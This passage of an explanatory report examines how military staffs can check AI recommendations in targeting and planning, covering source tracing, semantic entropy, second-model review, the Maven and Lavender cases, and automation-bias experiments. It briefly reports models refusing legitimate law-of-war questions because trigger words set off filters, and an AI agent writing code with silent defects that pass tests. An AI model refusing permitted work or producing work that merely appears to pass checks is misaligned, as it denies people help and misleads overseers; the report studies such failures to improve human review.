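The table compares how four checks would probably have handled the ship and the school. It splits the second-model check into two cases because the result depends on what information the second model can access.

| Check | Invented cargo | Old label on the school |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the claim to a dated original | Catches it if the reviewer reads the original | Passes it unless the reviewer acts on the date |
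| Ask the model repeatedly | Catches it if the answers vary | Passes it |
| Ask a second model with the same documents | Often catches it | Passes it |
| Ask a second model with outside sources | Often catches it | May catch it |
| Make a fresh observation | Catches it if someone can see the cargo | Catches it if the observer recognises a school |

### Trace each claim to a dated original

Source tracing means following a claim back to the observation on which it rests. A reviewer can do it in five steps:

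1. Split the recommendation into single claims. For the ship, these include which vessel it is and what it is carrying.
2. Ask for the document behind each claim and open the document itself, since a model's summary may contain the same error.
3. Check that the passage supports the claim and concerns the same ship and voyage.
4. Follow any references back to an observation, such as a photograph, an intercept or a customs inspection.
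5. Write down the date of the observation.

An invented cargo should fail at the second or third step. If the manifest lists water pumps and no other document mentions this ship's cargo, the claim has no support. If the chatbot has joined two genuine documents, the reviewer also has to ask for a source for the link, because a manifest and an intercept can both be authentic but refer to different ships.

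The school's label would pass the first four steps because the database entry was real, it referred to the right building, and the building had once belonged to the base. Only the date would raise a doubt, and only if the reviewer checked the right one. A record can include the date of its last review, the date of the image, and the date when someone last decided what the image showed. Several reviews left the Minab entry unchanged, so a recent review date would have been falsely reassuring.

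A newer image might not have been enough either. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, or from about 2019. The wall had appeared by 2016, so the image probably already showed it. If so, the label was older than the image, and the staff needed someone to look at the building again and reconsider what it was.

The older a label is, the more likely it is to be out of date. Suppose 2 percent of listed buildings change use each year. Of 1,000 labels, about 20 will be wrong after one year, 183 after ten years and 332 after 20. The 2 percent rate is hypothetical, but the Los Angeles Times found that some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Reviewers can check the oldest labels first, though an old label may still be correct.

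Tracing also prevents a reviewer from counting one source several times. A target folder, a map, a briefing slide and an AI summary may all describe a building as a naval facility. If all four took the label from the same database, they are one piece of evidence. The reviewer can also ask whether each document would have changed if the building had become a school. If not, its agreement is very weak evidence that the label is still correct.

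Software can make tracing faster. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline tool for the Brazilian Air Force that answers questions from technical manuals. It splits each manual into overlapping passages and stores the title and page number with each one. When an analyst asks a question, the tool finds the 20 passages closest to the question, reranks them with a more precise model and gives at most five to the language model. The answer cites its sources, so the analyst can open the right page. When someone uploads a new edition, the tool discards its saved search results so it doesn't reuse passages from the old one.

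In a pilot, four image analysts took a ten-question test with the manual open and averaged 26.5 minutes. The tool took 7.1 minutes and got eight questions right, the same score as the analysts. It answered the other two wrongly even though it had access to the correct manual. The analysts did not use the tool, so the pilot does not show whether its citations would help them catch such errors.

### Ask the same question repeatedly

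When a model has no firm basis for an answer, it may give a different one each time it is asked. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement by comparing what the answers mean, so "pumps for a water plant" and "water-plant pumps" count as the same answer.

The reviewer asks the same question, say, ten times, each time in a new conversation. Asking "Are you sure?" in the old conversation is a poor substitute because the model can see its first answer and may simply defend it. Software then groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is:

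H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

These are the results for ten answers about a ship's cargo:

| How the ten answers divide | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 |
| Nine agree and one differs | 0.47 |
| Groups of four, three, two and one | 1.85 |
| All ten differ | 3.32 |

Suppose four answers are weapons components, three are pumps, two are medical equipment and one is a refusal to identify the cargo. The entropy is 1.85 bits, which is too high to justify launching aircraft based on the most common answer. The analyst in the ship case could have run this test in minutes.

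Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, on subjects such as trivia, biology and arithmetic. When one wrong answer and one right answer were picked at random, the wrong one had the higher entropy about 79 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The models are now several generations old and none of the questions came from intelligence work, so the rate for a current military tool could be quite different.

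A detector of that quality might catch 70 percent of invented claims while flagging about 27 percent of correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 claims are invented, it will catch 14 and miss six, and it will flag about 265 correct claims. Only about one in 20 flagged claims will be invented. Flags are useful for deciding which claims to trace first, but a low score is no reason to skip tracing a claim that could start a battle.

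The method also misses consistent errors, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, because it detects only arbitrary ones. If a model interprets "vessel" in an intercept as this particular ship every time, all ten answers will agree and the entropy will be zero. A leading question can produce the same false agreement. Rewording the question helps, as does running the document search again in case the first search missed the relevant page.

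If a model with the old database entry had been asked ten times what the school building was, it would have given the same wrong answer each time. The entropy of its answers would have been zero, and a tool that displayed this as high confidence would have made the false label look more reliable.

### Ask a second model

A reviewer can use a second model to look for mistakes in the first one's work, preferably a model from a different developer, because models with similar training may make similar mistakes. The reviewer gives the second model the original documents and one claim, without the first model's reasoning, and asks whether the documents support the claim, contradict it or do not settle it. The second model must also quote the passage it relied on. The reviewer then checks the quotation against the original document, because the second model can also produce a false quotation.

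The analyst in the ship case used AI a second time to write up the finding, and the write-up repeated the same error in a more polished form. This did not check the finding, which would have required giving the AI the manifest and telling it to look for a problem.

A second model helps more when its mistakes differ from the first model's. Suppose the first invents a fact in 20 of 1,000 reports and the second misses a fifth of those inventions, so four get through. But if ten of the 20 come from an ambiguous passage that both models misread in the same way, the second will miss those ten and two of the others, so 12 get through. A staff can estimate this overlap by testing both models on old reports with known errors.

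Agreement between two models doesn't protect against an outdated record that both rely on. Both models' outputs would correctly match the database, which listed the Minab building as military. The second model might have found the error if it could search other sources. The school had been online for years, according to Just Security, and Albergotti mentions that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The benefit would come from the new source, which an officer with a search engine could also have found.

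### Check the rules as well as the facts

A recommendation may also depend on a rule, such as when a force may fire in self-defence. A model can misstate a rule as confidently as it can misstate a cargo. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. The models had to answer from memory, without the source text.

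One question covers how much force is allowed in self-defence. Under the doctrine, the force may be more intense than the hostile act, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what the situation requires. One false option is that the force must be strictly equal to the hostile act. This sounds responsible, and an officer who did not know the rule might well accept it.

The best models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4 percent correct across the categories, or roughly one wrong answer in 22. The weakest, Mistral 7B, averaged 81.1 percent, or nearly one wrong answer in five. Weaker models often chose options that contradicted explicit rules, which matters for units that need a small model to run without a network connection. Even the stronger models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning.

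Each question in the test offered the correct rule alongside two false ones, so a model only had to recognise it. The test therefore does not measure how often a model invents a rule when it writes freely. A planning tool has to supply the rule itself, which is probably harder. But a tool that retrieves the text should do better than a model working from memory, and models newer than those tested are already in use.

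Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions, and models from the same families then took the test. Johns and colleagues had people check every question against the source text. The questions that GPT wrote were the hardest for the other models.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused to answer questions about weapons control, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters. Refusals were rare. They can delay a decision, but the officer at least knows that the model hasn't answered.

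A legal adviser can check a rule much as they would a fact, by opening the cited paragraph and confirming the edition and date. Asking the model again may not help, because a model that has learned the wrong rule will tend to repeat it. Rules of engagement can also change during an operation, so a rule that was correct a day earlier may be out of date.

### Make a fresh observation

Of these checks, only a fresh observation can show directly that something has changed since someone made the record. Before looking, the reviewer should write down what would distinguish, for example, a naval building from a school. The naval building might have guards, military vehicles and a gate to the base, while the school might have a separate entrance, a playground and children arriving in the morning.

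The observation has to be recent and independent of the old record. The time of day also matters, because a night image could show an empty building whether it is a school or a naval facility. Whoever interprets the image should preferably not know the existing label, since someone who expects a naval facility may mistake a school wall for a security wall. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, told The Intercept (2026) that using outdated imagery was common, but that the imagery a targeting officer receives is "just the start" of checking a target.

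Automated image analysis can speed this up but may be wrong. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since then. The figures also cover only object recognition, whereas the Minab reviewers needed to notice a change in how people used a building.

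Cargo inside a ship is harder to observe than a building. Officials might ask the port that loaded it, look for photographs of the loading or arrange an inspection at the next port. Boarding the ship would also have revealed the cargo, but it risked a fight with China. It makes sense to try the easier and safer checks first, and in this case rereading the intelligence was enough.

The observation also has to reach the people who use the database. In 2019, the analyst made a good observation but recorded it in a tool that the target developers did not use.

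### How Central Command changed its checks

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

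Adding open-source intelligence is probably the most useful change to the software. If Maven checked the Minab label only against the old database, it would find no conflict to flag. A map listing or a school website gives it something else to compare with the label. The Decoder describes a similar proposal from targeting experts, in which software would check targets against services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person.

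Open sources can be wrong too. A school may have no website, and an enemy could list a missile depot as a clinic. A missing civilian listing therefore does not show that a building is military, and a listing should lead to a closer look. The summary of the changes gives no figures for how many bad records the new checks find or how many false alarms they raise.

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes. That is consistent with Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the school, since someone still has to approve a recommendation. But a commander who sees no flag on a target may assume it has been checked, which is a form of automation bias.

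Maven also cannot correct the official intelligence databases. The main one dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. If an analyst resolves a flag in Maven but nobody corrects the database, another tool can retrieve the same false label the next day. An officer who finds an error has to send the correction to the Defense Intelligence Agency, confirm that the entry has changed, and warn everyone who has already used the false label.

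## How reliably people catch machine errors

Checks such as looking up a barge in the port register or counting fuel day by day work only if someone decides to do them. The basic measure of a reviewer's success is the miss rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer approves. Nobody appears to have published a miss rate for officers reviewing military plans written by a language model. The closest experiments used pictures of aircraft, strike requests, computer code and medical images, and their results vary too much to give a single miss rate for a headquarters. They are more useful for explaining when people defer to a machine and when they ignore it.

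### Automation bias and anchoring

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that come from automation bias. In an error of commission, people act on wrong guidance without checking it adequately, as when an officer sends trucks to meet a barge that exists only in the tool's plan. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the system gave no alert, as when an officer lets three ships head for a pier with two berths.

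Omissions, such as a target left off a ranked list, are harder to notice because they leave nothing on the page to question. War on the Rocks points out that in the classic case of automation bias, the commander at least sees the alternatives before discounting them.

An exercise on 1 July 2025 shows how a staff and a tool can miss the same thing. Army strategists in training drew up a US response to a Chinese cyberattack, with the AI tool Donovan available. The lead facilitator noticed that the students' proposals ignored Taiwan, and Donovan did not mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute Donovan's omission to the model's inability to reason beyond familiar patterns. A simpler explanation is that nothing prompted the model to mention Taiwan, since neither the scenario nor the students' papers did.

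Anchoring is the pull of the first answer seen on every later judgment. Psychologists often measure the pull of advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

The weight a person gives to advice is (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If an officer expects to lose four ships, the tool predicts two and the officer settles on three, the weight is 0.5. A weight of zero means the officer ignored the tool, and a weight of one means the officer adopted its answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people move about 30 percent of the way towards advice on average. It also cites a study in which family doctors moved 54 percent of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk.

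Some movement toward the tool's estimate is sensible. If the officer and the tool are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, the midpoint is a better guess than either estimate. Anchoring does harm when the tool is wrong and the officer still leans toward its estimate after seeing evidence against it. An officer who reads the tool's estimate first is especially vulnerable because they have no initial estimate of their own to return to.

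### "The machine said it was okay"

Both biases seem to have affected players in a US Army War College wargame about US Army Pacific on 18 July 2025. The players were officers on a course for theatre army staffs, and one team had access to Donovan. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules permitted it, the players asked Donovan for a plan.

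The plan looked valid but ignored the limits on the team's resources. Thirty minutes into the game, the team realised that the plan could not work, but one member still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the first recommendation had anchored the team's thinking, and that the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course.

The players found the error half an hour late, and the delay hurt them. This would still count as a success in a simple tally of errors caught and missed. Comparing the plan's requirements with the forces available would have exposed the problem before play began.

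Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call their evidence anecdotal, since it concerns one team and one remark. Staffs also cling to bad plans when a respected colonel wrote them, and no other team received the same flawed plan from a human planner, so the episode cannot show how much of the team's reluctance was due to the machine.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

The largest experimental study of military personnel, however, found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI targeting tool and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky,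 2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the tool. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and more detailed information closed it.

This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a targeting tool suggests, but willingness to approve doesn't measure accuracy. Someone who is warier of every machine recommendation will stop some good strikes as well as some bad ones, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary reports how often participants caught a wrong recommendation.

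The participants also knew which information came from a machine, but officers often don't, and aversion to machines doesn't protect a commander who is unaware that one was involved. The false report about the Chinese ship looked like ordinary intelligence by the time it reached the people planning the boarding. In Israel, some officers worried that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or from software, according to the NZ Herald.

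Kahn and colleagues tested whether people switch to a wrong answer when advised to. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets took a short survey in which they judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

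The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer by eye. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and members of the public 18.2 percent. These rates are encouraging, but the true miss rates must be higher because the figures count only people who switched. There were only two possible answers, so when participants had already misidentified the aircraft, wrong advice confirmed their mistake, and these errors were not counted.

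The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of all trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. It is based on 516 trials by cadets, close to the total of about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include many trials in which the cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

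Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the source of the advice as thoroughly tested, even though the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A careful officer should be more willing to switch when there is a test record, but the cadets had only a description. A staff is in much the same position when a vendor says a tool is reliable but the staff has not seen the tests.

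The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey experiment, published in 2024, of 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that experiment, people who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and those who knew more were better calibrated. If officers follow the same pattern, a brief introduction to a new tool could make them trust it more than no introduction would. The students in the staff college's November 2025 wargame had two hours of training.

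In an Australian study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers video clips of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels of the kind that image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the presence of the labels nor their accuracy significantly affected the trainees' decisions.

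The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels might be inaccurate, which probably made the labels easier to ignore. The trainees could also look at the person and judge for themselves, whereas a planner who reads that a depot 300 kilometres away holds 400,000 litres cannot see the depot.

People behave differently when their own evidence is poor. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues showed participants aerial images for a fraction of a second each, asked whether one of the targets was an enemy or a civilian, and had a robot agree or disagree at random. When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. The participants were students and online volunteers rather than soldiers, and no lives were at stake. Still, a staff officer checking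 an estimate about an unfamiliar missile may be nearly as unsure as they were.

### Reviewing work by language models

The experiment most like reviewing an AI-written plan involved computer code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. The agent wrote correct code on a third of the tasks, made an error that caused the automatic tests to fail on another third, and left a silent defect on the rest. A silent defect was an error that passed the tests but broke a written requirement. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. A supply plan has a similar defect if it passes a constraint checker but relies on hoses that don't fit the pumps.

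Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, a miss rate of 61 percent. Success rates ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. In 79 percent of the misses, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. A commander therefore learns little from asking whether a reviewer is confident.

Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time spent making the repair, but successful reviewers also spent a larger share of the task without typing, which fits with reading and thinking. The brief huddles in the staff college's wargame left little time for reading or thinking.

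Programming skill also helped. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true of staff work, a logistics officer who rarely uses AI will review a supply plan better than an officer from another branch who uses it often.

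Showing people an AI's answer in advance can do harm even when they doubt it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which the AI had low confidence, where human judgement is most needed. When participants saw the model's two leading answers, they adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong, which shows a limited ability to tell the two apart. Even those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9 percent of the time.

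People also judge output by features that have little to do with accuracy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as signs that an answer was correct. Experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

### Experience, time pressure and explanations

Doctors are a useful comparison for staff officers because both are trained professionals who work under time pressure and whose mistakes can kill. Doctors also have longer experience with software that makes recommendations.

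In one often-cited experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
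|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated and were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and few hospitals would keep a product with that error rate. The order of events, with a run of good answers before the bad ones, may be the part of the study that applies best to a headquarters.

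Rosbach and colleagues studied a task closer to a loss estimate because the answer was a number. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7 percent of cases, an expert abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong AI advice. Overall, though, the experts did better with the AI than without it.

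Half the images came with a time limit. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and led experts to give more weight to the AI's estimate, which they already weighted almost as heavily as their own. A wargaming staff with 20 minutes for a turn might therefore accept no more bad loss estimates than a staff with a whole day, but its errors might be larger. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI.

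Findings conflict on whether explanations help. *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. A medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Both can be true if explanations mainly make people more willing to accept a recommendation, which improves decisions when the tool is usually right and worsens them when it is wrong. The medical review also reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, which suggests that an explanation is most useful when it shows the reviewer where to check.

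### Why people miss rare errors

Errors are harder to catch when a planning tool makes few of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in simulated images of baggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 percent when only one bag in 100 did. Later experiments suggested that people could see the tools just as well when they were rare but were more reluctant to report one, because "no" was nearly always the right answer.

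Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, who concluded that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with software that is constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed only one of 11. Eleven tasks by six people is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that alertness after a mistake may fade quickly.

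Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong ones, a miss rate of 40 percent, and mistakenly rejects 5 percent of the good ones. On average, the review turns out like this:

| | Wrong recommendations | Good recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 18 | 48.5 |
| Reviewer approves | 12 | 921.5 |
| Total | 30 | 970 |

The reviewer misses 12 errors and rejects 66.5 recommendations, of which only 18, or 27 percent, contain real errors. The reviewer correctly accepts 95 percent of the good recommendations, but there are so many of these that false alarms still outnumber the errors caught. A commander who looks into a few rejections and finds nothing wrong may start to overrule the reviewer.

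A second reviewer with the same abilities, working independently on what the first approved, misses 40 percent of the remaining 12 errors, or about five. If the second reviewer tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the first, all 12 get through. Most pairs of officers will fall between these two cases, as do two models with overlapping mistakes.

The second review also produces a higher proportion of false alarms than the first. An independent second reviewer catches about seven more errors but rejects another 46 good recommendations, so only about one in seven of these additional rejections is correct.

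Officers who work together often share blind spots because they have usually had the same training and read the same reports. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) argues that people are likely to overlook a machine's error when it matches their own assumptions. Its example is software that treats an unusual way of walking as a sign of a threat and flags a disabled civilian. A second reviewer will not help if both reviewers also find the walk suspicious. Likewise, a second planner will not help catch an outdated interception rate if both planners learned that rate.

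Making the tool more accurate still reduces the number of errors that get through, even if its reviewers become less alert. If the number of wrong recommendations per 1,000 fell from 30 to 10 and the miss rate rose from 40 to 70 percent, seven errors would get through instead of 12. But a staff that trusts a better tool may use it more. At 2,000 recommendations, 14 errors would get through, more than with the worse tool.

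### Lavender and the speed of approval

Lavender, an Israeli tool, gives Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. It became the best-known case of apparent automation bias in war after +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that officers had approved its suggestions with very little checking. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage quoted by a reader under Schneier's post, summarises reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza campaign and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

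One officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty seconds is enough to compare a name with a photograph but not to read the intelligence behind a score. According to +972's sources, officers often checked only that the target was a man. This check would catch almost none of the errors that matter, however alert the officer was.

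The reports are disputed. The legal journal *JUSTICE* explains that the Israeli military's stated principle is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. Drawing on later reporting by The Washington Post, they write that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept.

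That would move the responsibility but might not reduce the number of errors. If commanders lower the score a person needs to become a target, the list gets longer and contains a larger share of people who are not militants. An officer who then approves a name above the new cutoff is following the rules. Researchers would learn nothing about such a policy from psychology experiments on individual reviewers.

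The public evidence is not enough to judge how well Lavender's reviewers performed, because no independent source reports how many names they rejected or how many of the names they approved were wrong. The Israeli experiment does not settle the question either, because a soldier who considers a few scenarios in a survey may behave quite differently after approving hundreds of names during a war.

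### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Project Maven

Project Maven, the programme behind Maven Smart System, brought image-recognition software to US forces in Somalia in December 2017. In November 2026 the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of alleged US strikes in the two years before and after, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which follow from them:

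| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect the higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that hurt civilians also rose, from about nine of 64 to just over 30 of 153, but that difference could easily have arisen by chance.

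Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer required near certainty that they would not harm civilians. The looser rules alone could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike. Comparing the periods before and after Maven's arrival cannot separate the two effects. Researchers would need to know which strikes used the software, and the Pentagon keeps that secret. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise.

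The figures also do not measure human review. If Maven found more militants and commanders attacked more of them, civilian deaths could rise even if reviewers missed no machine errors. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound, but the analysis does not prove that Maven caused the increase.

A strike in Syria, which Shabibi also describes, shows how a correct output can still lead to a disaster. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew the right arm off a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A reviewer who checked only the detection would have approved it, because there was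 a vehicle, but someone also needed to check who was inside.

### How people do without the machine

People also make many mistakes on their own, so a high miss rate does not prove that a staff would do better without AI. In the Air Force's DASH 3 trial, fewer than half of the operators' own plans were viable. The Australian trainees did badly on some clips for reasons unrelated to AI. If the reported coefficients come from a standard logit model, they imply that in one set of clear clips the trainees chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when the approaching person held a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when the person held a camera. In the remaining camera cases, they shot someone who posed no threat.

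People can also make a fatal mistake by overriding a machine that is right. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) also describes how Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the computer flies it better and a correction makes a crash more likely. But engineers can test that software on thousands of nearly identical launches, while an operational plan may have no close precedent.

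*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Most of the experiments used systems much weaker than today's, but recent medical trials fit the pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the same year in which doctors working with AI made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but did not clearly beat the AI alone.

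A reviewer who is less accurate than the tool can still be useful. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer blocks 18 bad ones and 48.5 good ones. If the recommendations are targets and a rejection means another day of surveillance, stopping the bad ones is well worth the delays. If they are routine fuel deliveries, blocking the good ones might do more harm than the errors would have.

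### When review helped

Vaccaro and colleagues found that a person and an AI working together tended to outperform either one alone when the person was better than the AI at the task. Few officers will outperform a current model across a whole plan, but an officer can easily know more about one part of it, such as the state of a particular road.

Feedback may also help people catch errors. Participants in the programming experiment fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. The participants' confidence barely changed. Military reviewers seldom get such feedback, because a staff may never learn which of the plans it approved contained errors.

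Having people work on part of a problem without seeing the machine's answer also seems to help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who answered smaller component questions did not over-rely on the model in the same way as those who saw its two leading answers.

Human review between stages of the work can catch errors that a final review would miss. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compared social-science research that language models produced without constraints with research that had to pass human review at set points. Weak designs and infeasible analyses ended up in finished papers when there was no such review, whereas reviewers stopped many of the same weaknesses or at least recorded them. Review helped most with a historical dataset that had unfamiliar conventions, which the models had probably read the least about. Classified stock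 records and local unit abbreviations are likely to be just as unfamiliar to a commercial model.

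## How to organise a review that can catch errors

A headquarters can improve its chances of catching errors by deciding, before a review starts, who sees what, in which order and for how long, though nearly every measure takes extra time or staff. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from hospitals and airports, where people have long checked the work of machines and of one another.

### Estimate before seeing the answer

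Reviewers can write down their own estimate before seeing the tool's, or they can start from the tool's. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises research on both arrangements. Estimating first reduces reliance on wrong advice, but experts who do so also make less use of advice that is better than their own judgement. People who see the AI's answer first work faster and feel more confident.

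The radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022) agreed with the AI most closely when they saw its findings at the start. The AI was more accurate than they were, but they gained little from it because they also followed its mistakes.

People who are confident in their first estimate are less likely to switch to an AI's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions, rated their confidence from one to five and then saw an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42 percent, after allowing for whether the AI was right.

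*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 70 doctors, found no significant difference in overall score between those who saw the AI's diagnosis first (85 percent) and those who gave their own first (82 percent). Doctors without AI scored 75 percent. The AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI scored almost 90 percent by itself, so the trial mainly measured how well doctors used good advice. The argument for having reviewers make their own estimate first depends on what happens when the advice is wrong.

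Doctors took about 15 percent longer per case when they gave their own answer first, excluding those who did not follow the instructions. They pasted their answers in with the case, and this also seemed to sway the AI, even though it was told to analyse the case independently. Officers should therefore keep their estimate out of the prompt until the tool has answered.

Reviewers can do a quick calculation of their own without writing a rival plan. For the island garrison, an officer could note "ten days at 60,000 litres is 600,000, less whatever is in the depot today". This takes a minute, exposes the wrong total and gives the officer a reason to call the depot.

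### Give each part to someone who can judge it

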